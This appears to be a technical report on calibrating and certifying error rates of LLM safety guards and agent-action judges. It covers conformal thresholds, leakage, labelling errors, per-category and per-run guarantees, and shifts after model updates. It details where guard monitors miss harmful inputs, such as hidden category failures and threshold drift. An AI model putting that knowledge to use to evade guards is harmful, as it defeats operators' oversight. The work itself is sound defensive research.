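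An operator who has enough harmful examples can calculate both thresholds. The benign examples give the lowest threshold that meets the false positive target, and the harmful examples give the highest that meets the miss target. If these are 0.93 and 0.70, no single threshold meets both targets. The system can then block inputs above 0.93, let through those below 0.70, and send the rest to a larger guard or a human reviewer. Under the assumptions of the two rules, it automatically blocks no more benign inputs than the false positive target allows, and lets through no more harmful inputs without review than the miss target allows.

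## What must the held-out data satisfy?

The rules in the previous section assume that calibration examples and new inputs of the same class are exchangeable. Operators can break this assumption before launch by how they collect, label or reuse examples, and live traffic may drift from the calibration data later. The calculation uses only scores and counts, so it doesn't show when the assumption fails.

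### Examples the guard has not trained on

A guard tends to be more accurate on examples from its training data than on new ones. If the calibration set contains training examples, the harmful ones score higher than new harmful examples would, and the benign ones score lower than new benign examples would. A threshold based on the harmful scores then misses more live attacks than the guarantee allows, and one based on the benign scores blocks too much harmless traffic.

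Suppose that, at some threshold, a guard misses 0.5% of the harmful examples it trained on and 4% of new ones. If 80% of the harmful examples in the calibration set come from the guard's training data, the expected miss rate on that set is 0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 4% = 1.2%, less than a third of the rate on new examples. A larger sample with the same mixture would make the operator more confident in the 1.2% estimate without bringing it closer to 4%.

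Public benchmarks are a risky source of held-out data because guard developers also train on public data. Using a benchmark's official test split only partly helps. A guard trained on the training split has still learned how the benchmark's examples are written and labelled, so it may perform better on the test split than on the operator's traffic.

Searching the training data for exact matches can miss overlap with the held-out data. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, fine-tuned a language model on a public set of safety conversations to see how this would affect a classifier that reads the model's activations. They first removed 7,598 training examples whose prompt matched an item in their own data word for word. The remaining conversations still contained 763 items from their own data in other user messages, including 7.9%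 of the benign prompts they used to set and test the threshold. Their results held up without the overlapping items, but they could not rule out paraphrases.

Operators can't run even this check if they can't see the guard's training data. Text written after the guard's release, such as their own logged traffic, is a safer source.

### Choosing on one set and certifying on another

As with testing many thresholds, certifying the best of several prompts or guards on the data used to choose it can reward luck. To see how much this matters, take candidates with a true miss rate just above 1%, so that none deserves a 1% certificate. Each has a 5% chance of catching all 299 harmful examples in the test described earlier. If the candidates make their errors independently, the chance that at least one passes grows quickly:

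| Candidates | Chance that at least one passes with 299 examples | Examples needed after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 299 |
| 5 | 22% | 459 |
| 20 | 64% | 597 |
| 100 | 99% | 757 |

The remedy is again the Bonferroni correction, which gives each of N certificates an error probability of δ/N. It relies on the union bound: the probability that at least one certificate is wrong is at most the sum of their individual probabilities of being wrong. A candidate with no misses then needs n examples, where

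n ≥ ln(N/δ) / −ln(1 − α),

so even 100 candidates require only about two and a half times as many examples as one. Candidates tested on the same prompts usually share some errors, which makes the chances in the middle column too high, but the correction works either way.

*Certified Adaptive Refresh* (Dubey and Huo, 2026) simulates the same problem for conformal thresholds. The paper concerns question-answering systems that return a set of possible answers, and a miss is a set without the correct one. Dubey and Huo gave random calibration scores to several candidates, set each threshold for a 10% miss rate and picked the candidate with the lowest threshold, because a low threshold keeps answer sets small. The candidates were equally good, so their thresholds differed only by chance. The table shows average miss rates over 50,000 trials.

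| Candidates | Threshold from the data used to choose | Threshold from fresh data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 10.0% |
| 20 | 14.2% | 10.0% |
| 100 | 15.9% | 9.9% |

An operator can avoid this inflation by choosing a candidate first and then calibrating it on new examples. This requires no correction, however many candidates the operator rejected. If new examples are scarce, the operator can list the candidates in advance, certify them all with the union bound and choose among those that pass. Certificates the operator computed and discarded still count towards N. Dubey and Huo prove that both approaches are valid.

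Jawad and colleagues took the second approach in the simpler of their two methods, with 20 candidate prompts. On BIPIA, a benchmark of instructions hidden in documents, they used 600 examples to write the prompts, 1,800 to certify and choose among them, and about 600 for a final test. They used the 903 harmful certification examples to decide which prompts passed, and the 897 benign ones to choose which of those to deploy.

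The correction makes certification harder when data are scarce. Another of their datasets, Deepset, left only 149 harmful examples for certification. With 20 prompts and a total error probability of 10%, a prompt can miss at most five of them (3.4%) to be certified for a 10% miss rate. A single prompt fixed in advance could miss up to nine. Across two datasets, two models and three targets, the method could not certify any prompt in four of the twelve settings.

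Their second method certified a prompt in all twelve. It rewrites prompts in response to earlier certification results, so the list of candidates isn't fixed in advance. To keep the bound valid, the software limits what the search can learn from the harmful certification examples:

1. It computes an upper bound on the new prompt's miss rate from training data. If this already exceeds the target, it rejects the prompt without using the certification data.
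2. Otherwise, it computes the same bound from the certification data. If the training bound is higher, it reports that one, and the search learns only that the check succeeded.
3. If the training bound isn't higher, it reports a rounded estimate from the certification data and records a failure. The search has to stop once the failures have used up the error allowance.

Jawad and colleagues repeated this procedure on 50 random splits of BIPIA. With a target miss rate of 20%, it certified a prompt on 49 splits, and all 49 prompts met the target on test data, with an average miss rate of 9%. With a target of 30%, it certified a prompt on all 50 splits, and all 50 prompts met the target, with an average miss rate of 15%. Both targets are much looser than the 1% in the examples above, so these results don't show how often the method would find a usable prompt at 1%.

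An operator can fit a temperature and set a conformal threshold on the same examples, because temperature scaling doesn't change how the inputs rank by score. But choosing a prompt or training a classifier on hidden states can change that ranking, so the operator needs separate examples for those steps.

Separating the data further can help with measures that may rise or fall as the threshold moves, such as the share of blocked inputs that are benign. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, studied question-answering systems that answer only when they are confident enough. They constructed a case with independent data in which the most permissive threshold that looked acceptable on the calibration set gave an error rate among accepted answers above the target. They fix this by using one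 dataset to propose thresholds, a second to certify a safe starting point and a third to choose the final threshold near it.

### Labels that follow the operator's policy

A certificate for the miss rate covers whatever the labellers counted as harmful. If the operator's policy differs from the benchmark's, the labels need conversion, and the converted data can omit cases that the policy covers. Jawad and colleagues turned BeaverTails, a general safety dataset, into a test for leaks of private information. They labelled privacy violations as harmful and safe responses as benign, and discarded all other harms. Yet the starting prompt had the guard allow harmful advice that discloses no private data. The benign pass rates of 96% and 97% therefore exclude some of the responses that the policy allows.

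Plain labelling mistakes limit how low a miss rate the operator can certify. Let e be the share of the "harmful" set that is really benign under the policy, M the guard's true miss rate and F its false positive rate. If the mislabelled examples resemble ordinary benign traffic, then

measured miss rate = (1 − e)M + e(1 − F).

With e = 2% and F = 1%, a guard that misses nothing has a measured miss rate of 0.02 × 0.99 = 1.98%. In a set of 1,000, that gives about 20 apparent misses and a 95% Clopper–Pearson bound of 2.9%. Collecting more examples with the same error rate brings the bound closer to 1.98% but not below it, so such data cannot certify a 1% miss rate.

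Lowering the threshold enough to bring the measured rate down to 1% would block half of the mislabelled examples, and therefore about half of all similar benign traffic. Real labelling mistakes are often borderline cases that score higher than ordinary traffic, so the share of ordinary traffic blocked would probably be smaller.

Harmful examples in the benign set cause the opposite problem by pushing the threshold up. Shire and Kim tested an extreme case by setting a threshold for a 1% false positive rate on 1,000 prompts, ten of which were harmful prompts with very high scores. Their classifiers caught 35% to 72% of harmful prompts with clean data, but only 0.6% to 1.7% with the contaminated data. Random labelling mistakes would do less damage than prompts picked for their high scores, but the experiment shows how heavily such a threshold depends on a few examples.

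Both kinds of mistake make the guard less useful, but they don't usually make the promised error rate lower than the true one. Harmful inputs that labellers overlook are more dangerous, because they never enter the harmful set. If labellers overlook 2% of harmful inputs and the guard misses all of those too, then with a certified miss rate of 1% on the rest, the true miss rate can be as high as 0.98 × 1% + 2% = 2.98%. Labellers and the guard are likely to miss some of the same inputs, since subtle harm is hard for both to detect.

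The error rate of automatic labelling could well be 2% or higher. In the verdict-correction experiments described earlier, GPT-5-Nano's labels matched WildGuardMix's human labels on 93% of items, though some of the mismatches came from differences in policy.

An operator can remove most false misses with little effort by having a second person review the examples that the guard missed. The reviewer should also see some that the guard caught, without being told which are which, so that they don't excuse the guard's mistakes. To find overlooked harm, the operator has to review a random sample of traffic that the first labellers marked benign.

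### Examples that depend on one another

The Clopper–Pearson bound assumes that examples are drawn independently, but benchmark prompts often come from the same template and logged messages from the same conversation. Suppose 300 harmful prompts consist of ten variants of each of 30 jailbreak templates, and the guard misses none. Counting 300 independent examples gives an upper bound of 1.0% on the miss rate. If the guard always gives variants of a template the same verdict, the operator has tested only 30 independent cases, and the bound is 9.5%.

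Most sets fall between these extremes. For groups of equal size g, a common approximation of the effective number of examples is

n_eff = n / (1 + (g − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between errors in the same group. With ρ = 0.2, the 300 prompts are worth about 107 independent ones, and the bound is about 2.8%. This approximation is useful for planning, but it can't replace a certificate.

Researchers differ in how thoroughly they handle duplicates. In the second phase of their study, Shire and Kim grouped near-duplicates and kept each group in a single split, so that variants of one prompt couldn't appear in both calibration and test data. Jawad and colleagues dropped only exact duplicates. One of their datasets includes attacks made with a few jailbreak templates and encodings, so its 140 harmful certification examples probably provide less information than 140 independent examples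 would.

A valid solution is to group the examples by source and draw one at random from each group. If the groups are independent, so are the selected examples. The guarantee then weights every source equally, regardless of how many messages it contributed.

For a chatbot, it may be better to treat each conversation as one example and use its highest score. The threshold then limits the share of benign conversations with any blocked message. This is much stricter than limiting the share of benign messages blocked. With a false positive rate of 1% per message and independent errors, 18% of benign 20-message conversations would have at least one message blocked. Calibrating by conversation accounts for this if the calibration conversations are about as long as the live ones.

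### A sample for every promise

A guard can have a low overall miss rate and still fail badly in one category. Suppose it misses 10 of 2,000 harmful requests, and all 10 are among the 50 about weapons. The 95% upper bound on the overall miss rate is 0.85%, but the guard missed 20% of the weapons requests. The overall miss rate also depends on the mix of categories, so it would rise if weapons requests became more common.

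To promise a miss rate of at most 1% in each of twelve categories, with 95% confidence for each promise, an operator needs at least 299 examples per category, or 3,588 in total, even if the guard misses none. For 95% confidence that all twelve promises hold together, the union bound raises the minimum to 546 per category, or 6,552 in total. Guards with a separate threshold for each label, such as HaloGuard, need a separate calibration sample for each threshold that has a guarantee.

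Small category samples can still reveal large drops in detection. Shire and Kim kept between 47 and 99 harmful prompts for each of three categories to check for such drops after a model changed. Even with no misses, 47 examples can certify only that the miss rate is at most 6.2%, and 99 examples that it is at most 3.0%.

The same applies to benign traffic. Jawad and colleagues point out that their benign pass rate is an average, so error rates may differ between groups of users. An operator who promises low false positive rates in both English and Arabic needs benign examples in both languages.

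### The same pipeline in calibration and deployment

The operator has to calibrate the full system that produces the score, including the prompt template, the precision of the weights, the maximum input length and the rule for reading the guard's answer. Quantisation, which stores weights at lower precision to save memory, can change the logits slightly, and even a small change could matter at a 1% threshold.

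In their experiments, Jawad and colleagues capped BIPIA documents at 2,000 characters, so the certificate doesn't cover longer ones. Their software allows an input when it can't parse the guard's reply, so attacks allowed this way count toward the miss rate. They also excluded six test examples that the model provider's content filter had rejected. A live system has to block or allow such inputs, and the test needs to treat them the same way.

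Replacing the model is a larger change. Dubey and Huo swapped the model in a question-answering system for a smaller one and aimed for a miss rate of 10%. The miss rate was 15.4% when they set the threshold using the old model's scores and 8.9% when they used scores from the new model.

Shire and Kim measured the effect on safety classifiers more systematically. They studied activation probes, not LLM guards. Each probe was a logistic regression that read the hidden states of a language model (the backbone) and flagged harmful prompts. They set its threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, then replaced the backbone with a successor without changing the probe or threshold. The experiment covered 16 public model updates, two of them tested on two datasets, for 18 cases in total. They trained five probes per case and averaged the error rates over 1,000 random splits of the benign prompts into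 calibration and test sets.

The false positive rate at least doubled in ten cases and fell by more than half in one. The largest rise, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came when the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B v0.1 replaced the base model. The table shows this and five other cases.

| Backbone update | False positive rate multiplied by | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% |
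| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to first fine-tuned version | 5.9 | 71.0% → 89.8% |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B, last post-training step | 1.06 | 83.1% → 83.5% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% → 36.5% |

(The multipliers average the ratio from each random division, so the first isn't exactly 15.12 / 1.01.)

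The ranking of prompts hardly changed. The probability that a probe scored a random harmful prompt above a random benign one moved by at most 0.6 percentage points. The updates had mainly shifted and stretched the scores, so a fixed threshold fell at a different point in their distribution. An operator who monitored only ranking quality would have missed the problem, even in the last case, where the probe's detection rate fell by half.

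Setting a new threshold largely restored the false positive rate. In the nine cases of the study's first phase, Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored benign prompts through the new backbone and recomputed the 1% threshold, which brought the average false positive rates back to between 0.98% and 1.02%. This required no new labels, but it didn't always restore detection. With the new threshold, the Mistral probe in the table's first row caught 35.1% of harmful prompts, down from 39.6% before the update. Because their method targets exactly 1% on the calibration prompts, an operator who wants a certificate should apply one of the stricter rules from the previous section to the new scores.

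The study can't show which kinds of update are riskiest. Eight of the ten large increases were in the first phase, where almost all updates replaced a base model with its instruction-tuned version and both models received raw text without a chat template. The second phase used mostly instruction-tuned models with their own templates. In three of its nine cases, including the OLMo-2 case with the 5.9-fold increase, the input text changed along with the weights. Hardware mattered much less. Running one model on a different type of graphics processor changed the hidden states slightly but moved the false positive rate by less than 0.3% of its original value.

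Shire and Kim's results are indirect evidence about guard models. They left successive Llama Guard releases out of their main test cases because those releases changed the definitions of harm as well as the weights. A new guard version can therefore require new labels as well as a new threshold.

The chance of issuing at least one wrong certificate also grows with repeated updates. Dubey and Huo calculate that if an operator issues 100 independent certificates, each with a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 99.4%. Dividing the 5% evenly among them reduces this to 4.9%. An operator who doesn't know how many updates are coming can keep the overall chance of error within a limit δ by giving the r-th certificate an error probability of 6δ/(π²r²), because these probabilities never total more than δ. With δ = 5%, the first certificate gets 3.0% and the tenth gets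 0.03%, so later certificates need more data or have looser bounds.

### Checklist before issuing a certificate

- Use examples that are newer than the guard, or check them against its training data, including paraphrases and later turns in conversations.
- Write down every prompt, guard and setting tried on the certification data. Correct for all of them, or certify the winner on fresh examples.
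- Label by the deployed policy, and estimate the labelling error rate. Don't promise an error rate below it.
- Group examples by template, source or conversation before counting them.
- Collect enough examples for each class, category or language that has its own promise.
- Record the exact model version, template, precision, length limit and parsing rule. If any of them changes, rescore the stored examples and recalibrate before deployment.

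## What does a valid guarantee leave open even when nothing has shifted?

If an operator has completed the whole checklist and live traffic comes from the same source as the calibration data, the certificate is valid. But it bounds only one of the two error rates, and only as an average over single decisions. Its confidence level can also mislead, because it isn't the probability that the certificate the operator holds is true.

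### Meeting a target by blocking everything

A bound on the miss rate doesn't limit the false positive rate, or vice versa. For example, a guard that assigns scores at random can keep its miss rate at 5% by blocking 95% of all traffic.

Even a good guard can end up with a similar result if there is too little data. The marginal rule for misses sets the threshold at the j-th smallest of m harmful scores, where j is (m + 1)α rounded down. If j is 0, the guard has to block everything. This happens with fewer than 19 harmful examples at a 5% target and fewer than 99 at a 1% target.

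Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, calls such certificates vacuous and counts how often they occur. The paper studies guards for agents, which are language models that use tools to do things such as send emails or move money. Before each action, a second model, the judge, scores how likely the action is to break a policy, and the software blocks the action if the score reaches the threshold. Ray had 23 judges, including Llama Guard 3, score 132 instructions (35 attackers' goals and 97 ordinary user tasks) from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents.

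Each calibration used half of the data, which contained only 17 or 18 harmful examples. At a 5% target, (m + 1)α is at most 0.95, so the rule blocked everything for all 23 judges. At 10%, j is 1 and the threshold is the lowest harmful score in the calibration half, so one low-scoring attack can determine how much harmless traffic the system blocks. With Google's Gemma 2 9B as the judge, the system missed 1.0% of attacks at this target but blocked 78% of user tasks.

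Ray tested four targets for each judge, which gave 92 results. In 24 of them, the system blocked everything. In another 26, the upper confidence limit on the miss rate was within the target. In the remaining 42, the observed miss rate was within the target but the upper limit was above it, and Ray doesn't count those as confirmed.

A better judge can meet the same target while flagging far fewer compliant actions. In a smaller test with 60 labelled agent actions, Ray set a 10% miss target for four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model. The second column gives the probability that the judge scores a random violation above a random compliant action.

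| Judge | Ranking quality | Miss rate | Compliant actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.53 | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.92 | 6.9% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.98 | 6.4% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.998 | 3.8% | 4% |

All four judges met the target, but the smallest, which was barely better than chance, did so by blocking everything. It still blocked everything when Ray relaxed the target to 30%. A certificate for misses is therefore uninformative without the false positive rate at the same threshold. Ray recommends setting limits on both, such as a miss rate of at most 5% and at most 10% of compliant actions blocked.

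### Averages over categories and individual requests

In an earlier example, a low overall miss rate hid a 20% miss rate for weapons requests. The size of a category limits how large such a hidden failure can be. Suppose malware requests make up 5% of harmful traffic:

| Category | Harmful requests | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | 500 | 100 | 20% |
| Everything else | 9,500 | 0 | 0% |
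| Total | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

If a category makes up 5% of harmful traffic, the guard can miss up to 20% of the harmful requests in it and still have an overall miss rate of 1%. In general, an overall miss rate of α allows a miss rate of up to α/w in a category with share w. At an overall rate of 1%, the guard could miss every harmful request in a category with a 1% share. The same arithmetic applies to languages and groups of users.

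Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) use a medical example to describe the problem in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*. A doctor's predictions could be right for 95% of patients overall and wrong for every patient under 25. Each patient would prefer a guarantee for someone with their own age, symptoms and history.

Without assumptions about the data, no useful method can provide a guarantee that holds for each individual case. Barber and colleagues credit this result to Vovk's *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) and to a 2014 paper by Lei and Wasserman. It applies to methods that predict a number by giving an interval. If the interval must contain the true value with 95% probability for every possible patient, under any distribution of the data, its expected length is infinite except for patient profiles that have a positive probability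 of recurring exactly.

Similar reasoning applies to guards. A calibration set contains a tiny fraction of possible requests. Unless the operator assumes that similar requests behave alike, any request outside the set could be a harmful one that the guard wrongly scores as safe. A system that guaranteed at least a 99% probability of blocking each harmful request, whatever the traffic, would have to block almost every unfamiliar request with that probability, including benign requests.

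A weaker goal is a 1% miss rate in every group that makes up at least 5% of harmful traffic, however the group is defined. The operator can achieve this by certifying an overall miss rate of 1% × 5% = 0.05%, because a group's miss rate is at most the overall rate divided by the group's share of harmful traffic. With no misses and 95% confidence, this takes 5,990 harmful examples, compared with 299 for certifying a 1% overall rate. It also requires a lower threshold, which blocks more benign traffic. Barber and colleagues prove for prediction intervals that no distribution-free method can do much better than this. The goal is hard to meet because it covers arbitrary groups, including one made up of the requests the guard handles worst.

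The practical alternative, called Mondrian conformal prediction, is to define the groups in advance and calibrate each one separately. *Conditional validity of heteroskedastic conformal regression* (2023) states that the error bound then holds in each group as long as the data are exchangeable within that group. *Conformal Prediction* (2020), a review of the field, advises using group-wise guarantees whenever there is enough data.

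Calibrating by group takes a lot of data when a group is rare. To find 299 malware requests by sampling harmful traffic at random, an operator would need about 5,980 harmful requests, almost as many as the 0.05% overall bound requires. Calibrating by group therefore saves data only if the operator can collect malware requests directly, though it also avoids imposing a very low threshold on all other categories. Separate guarantees for each language and each category don't cover their combinations. Ten languages and twelve categories make 120 combinations, which would need at least 35,880 examples at 299 each.

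Separate group thresholds also require the system to recognise each request's group at runtime. Software can usually identify a request's language, but a guard that misses a malware request may not recognise it as malware. The operator can instead apply the lowest group threshold to all traffic, which meets every group's miss target but produces more false positives.

Barber and colleagues also study an intermediate guarantee of average coverage over groups of similar inputs, such as patients close to a given patient by some measure. The prediction intervals have to widen as the family of groups becomes more complex. For a guard, the operator would first have to choose a measure of similarity between requests, and the guarantee's relevance would depend on that choice.

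### The chance that a blocked request is harmful

Someone reviewing blocked requests needs to know the probability that a blocked request is harmful. Unlike the two error rates, this probability depends on how common harmful requests are.

Suppose 1 in 1,000 requests is harmful, and the guard has a miss rate of 5% and a false positive rate of 1%. Out of 100,000 requests:

| | Total | Blocked | Let through |
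|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Benign | 99,900 | 999 | 98,901 |

The system blocks 1,094 requests, of which 95 (8.7%) are harmful. If the operator suspended users after a single blocked request, about 91% of the suspensions would follow a harmless request.

For a miss rate M, a false positive rate F and a share π of harmful traffic, the formula is

share of blocked requests that are harmful = π(1 − M) / (π(1 − M) + (1 − π)F).

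The result changes dramatically with π:

| Harmful share of traffic | Share of blocked requests that are harmful |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% |

A test set that is half harmful therefore badly misrepresents what reviewers will see. If the 5% and 1% are upper bounds, the true rates may be lower, and a larger share of blocked requests may be harmful.

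When harmful requests are rare, reducing false positives raises the share of flagged requests that are harmful much more than reducing misses does. If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, catching every harmful request would raise that share from 8.7% to only 9.1%. Lowering the false positive rate from 1% to about 0.1% would raise it to roughly half.

An operator who doesn't know π can label a random sample of blocked requests and measure the share directly. A Clopper–Pearson interval shows how precise the estimate is. The operator has to repeat the measurement when the mix of harmful and benign traffic changes, even if both error rates stay the same.

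### Errors accumulate over a conversation or a run

A guard makes many decisions during a conversation or an agent's run, so its errors accumulate. As the earlier example showed, a false positive rate of 1% per message can interrupt 18% of benign 20-message conversations. Similarly, if an agent attempts 20 forbidden actions and the guard misses each one independently with probability 5%, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%.

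Ray's method divides the allowed risk among the steps. Let H be the maximum number of steps in a run and δ the acceptable probability that the guard lets through at least one violation during the run (not the error probability of a certificate). The method calibrates the miss rate at each step to δ/H. By the union bound, the probability of at least one miss in the run is at most H × δ/H = δ. The errors don't have to be independent, but violations in calibration and deployment must be exchangeable. The guarantee is marginal. A separate theorem adds a safety margin for attackers who alter the judge's input.

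For a 5% risk over 20 steps, the target is 0.25% per step. The operator then needs at least 399 harmful examples to avoid blocking everything, compared with 19 for a 5% target. The stricter target can also raise the false positive rate. In one of Ray's simulations, the judge's scores follow two bell curves, with violations averaging 2.5 standard deviations above compliant actions. In that model, a 5% miss rate means blocking about 20% of compliant actions, and a 0.25% miss rate means blocking about 62%.

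With 20-step runs and a 5% target, the simulated guard let through at least one violation in 4.9% of runs. This is close to the target because every step appears to have been a violation. In ordinary use, most steps are harmless, so a per-step limit of δ/H (5%/20 = 0.25%) is too strict. If 1 step in 100 is a violation, a 20-step run contains 0.2 violations on average, and the chance of a miss is at most 0.2 × 0.25% = 0.05%, a hundredth of the target.

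Calibrating on whole runs avoids dividing by H. In Ray's version, a run has a loss of 1 if its lowest-scoring violation falls below the threshold, and conformal risk control limits the expected loss to δ. With a 5% target, 19 runs are enough to allow a threshold other than block-all, however many steps each run has. The runs must be exchangeable as wholes, and every violation in them needs a label.

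Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DreamGuard*, apply the same idea to false alarms. DreamGuard is a trained detector for agents, not a frozen guard model. It keeps a summary of the run so far and predicts how the next action would change the risk. The developers take the highest risk score in each of n safe runs, much like the earlier suggestion for chatbot conversations. They then set the threshold for interrupting a run by the split-conformal rule, except that they cap k, the rank of the score used as the threshold, at n. This controls the share of safe runs with at least one false alarm, but not the miss rate.

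Capping k at n can break the guarantee when there are few runs. With 30 safe runs and α = 1%, the original rule would set k at 31 and never raise an alarm. The capped rule uses the highest of the 30 scores instead, so the detector can still raise alarms, but the false alarm probability can be as high as 1/31, or 3.2%, which is above the 1% target.

Lin and colleagues report false alarms in 3.7% of safe held-out runs from SafetyDrift, the benchmark they used for calibration. All the false alarm rates in that comparison are multiples of 1/27, so this is probably one false alarm in 27 safe runs. If so, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is 16%. In a separate live test, they set α to 0.6, which would allow false alarms in up to 60% of safe runs. The agent still completed 90% of the benign tasks in that test, but a much lower completion rate would also have been consistent with the guarantee.

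Calibrating on recorded runs is also limited because blocking an action can change what the agent does next. Ray proves that two agents can behave identically without a guard and still require different amounts of blocking with one. After a block, one agent might stop while the other tries a new forbidden action. In a live experiment with 389 tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without the guard and 5 succeeded only with it. With a more permissive guard, these figures were 29 and 22. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a guard as evidence that blocking changes what agents do next.

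Unguarded runs can't certify a miss rate for whole runs if the agent may continue after a block. A bound on false alarms is less vulnerable to this problem. The guard changes nothing before its first alarm, so the chance of at least one alarm is the same in guarded and unguarded runs.

### Confidence levels and the share of false certificates

At a 90% confidence level, a test has at most a 10% chance of issuing a false certificate. The share of issued certificates that are false can be much larger than 10% if the test rarely issues any.

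Suppose 100 guards take the earlier test, in which a guard must catch all 299 harmful examples to earn a certificate for a 1% miss rate at 95% confidence. Twenty of them deserve to pass:

| True miss rate | Guards | Chance of passing | Expected certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 1% | 80 | 5% | 4.0 |
| 0.5% | 20 | 22% | 4.5 |

The test guarantees that each guard that should fail has only a 5% chance of passing, but 47% of the expected certificates still go to such guards. The arithmetic is the same as for blocked requests, where a small error rate applied to a large group produced most of the blocks.

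*Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) measured this effect in offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns from recorded runs instead of trial and error. The method gives each run a safety score and keeps those above a threshold for training. It uses 200 labelled runs and the Learn-then-Test procedure to try to certify, with 90% confidence, that at most 25% of the runs it keeps are unsafe. If the first threshold fails, it issues no certificate.

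They repeated the calibration 6,000 times for each task, using data with known labels:

| Task | Calibrations that issued a certificate | Calibrations that issued a false one | Share of certificates that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 65% | 4.3% | 7% |
| HalfCheetah | 24% | 4.7% | 20% |
| PointGoal2 | 5% | 4.7% | 100% |
| Ant | 0.4% | 0.4% | 100% |

The third column never exceeds 10%, so the guarantee held for every task. But on PointGoal2 and Ant, every certificate was false. No threshold on the method's list could bring the unsafe share down to 25% for these tasks, so the method could issue a certificate only when a lucky sample made that share look lower than it was.

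The last column is the conditional false-certification rate, which has a simple upper bound:

P(false | issued) = P(issued and false) / P(issued) ≤ δ / P(issued),

where δ is again the certificate's error probability, here 10%. If the test issues certificates 65% of the time, at most 15% of them are false. At 24%, the limit is 42%, and at 5%, the bound allows all of them to be false.

An operator with a single calibration sample doesn't know P(issued). Haroon and Fleming estimate it from the same labels and use a cautious version of the estimate in the bound. They tested this bound on 40 combinations of task and trained scorer. It held in all 24 where at least a tenth of calibrations produced a certificate, but in only one of the other 16. Where it failed, they had overestimated P(issued) by a factor of 3 to 13. Estimating the chance of a false certificate directly from the sample was much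 worse, giving 4% on average when the actual figure was 43%, because samples that earn a certificate tend to look safer than the data they come from.

The same problem can arise with a rule that always returns a threshold. An operator might discard every guard whose threshold blocks almost everything. The confidence level applies to all the thresholds the rule returned, including the discarded ones, so the share of failures among those still in use can be higher than that level implies.

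More data reduces the problem because good guards pass more often. With 2,000 harmful examples, a test for a 1% miss rate can allow up to 12 misses at 95% confidence. A guard with a true miss rate of 0.5% then passes 79% of the time instead of 22%. In the example with 100 guards, the expected number of deserved certificates rises from 4.5 to 16, while the number of false ones falls to about 3, or 16% of all certificates. A customer who sees only a certificate should therefore ask how many guards or versions took the test and how many passed.

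## What happens to the guarantee when live traffic differs from the calibration data?

A valid certificate can fail once live traffic comes from a different source. How it fails depends on whether the change is in the kinds of text people send, the share of it that is harmful, or the operator's definition of harmful. In published tests, some thresholds set for a 5% false positive rate on curated prompts blocked about 30% of harmless prompts from real users. Other thresholds worked almost as well on new data as on old.

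### Three kinds of shift

The guard may score new kinds of text differently, such as messages in another language or logs of an agent's actions. Both error rates can then change, even though the policy is the same and the old labels are still correct. Probability calibration can fail too. A score of 0.8 is right only on average over the inputs that receive it, and that average can change when the mix of inputs changes.

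If only the share of harmful inputs changes, both error rates stay the same, because each is calculated within one class. But precision, the share of blocked inputs that are harmful, changes, and so does the probability that an input with a given score is harmful.

*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss of precision in a system that sorts users' requests by intent and abstains when unsure. Requests outside the system's scope made up 6.25% of the original data. When their share rose to 30%, precision fell to 75.3%, below the study's default target of 90%.

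The harmful share of traffic rarely changes alone. A surge in attacks may consist mostly of one new jailbreak, which can also change the miss rate.

An operator who rewrites the policy changes what the label means. The same texts get the same scores, but some now belong to the other class. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful, and the operator then bans another 200, such as questions about medication doses, of which the guard already blocked two.

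| Policy | Harmful | Missed | Miss rate | Benign | Blocked | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 100 | 5 | 5% | 9,900 | 99 | 1.0% |
| New | 300 | 203 | 68% | 9,700 | 97 | 1.0% |

The guard blocks the same 194 requests under both policies, so its scores and blocking rate do not show that the miss rate has risen from 5% to 68%, and detecting the change requires new labels.

*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) builds an extreme version of this problem from 64 pairs of email tasks. The tasks in each pair are byte-for-byte identical, but a separate policy allows the reply in one and forbids it in the other. A detector that reads only the text, and always gives the same text the same verdict, must get one task in each pair wrong. A detector that also reads the policy can decide all 128 cases correctly.

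| What changes | False positive and miss rates | Precision | Probability calibration | Share of all traffic blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of input | May change | May change | May change | May change |
| Only the share of harmful inputs | Hold | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Only the meaning of the label | May change | May change | May change | Holds |

### How far an error rate can move

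Let P be the distribution of benign scores in the calibration source and Q their distribution in live traffic. The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities of any set of scores under the two distributions:

TV(P, Q) = max over all sets A of |Q(A) − P(A)|

For a fixed threshold t, one of these sets contains every score above t. Its probability is the false positive rate, so

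live false positive rate − old false positive rate = Q(score > t) − P(score > t) ≤ TV(P, Q).

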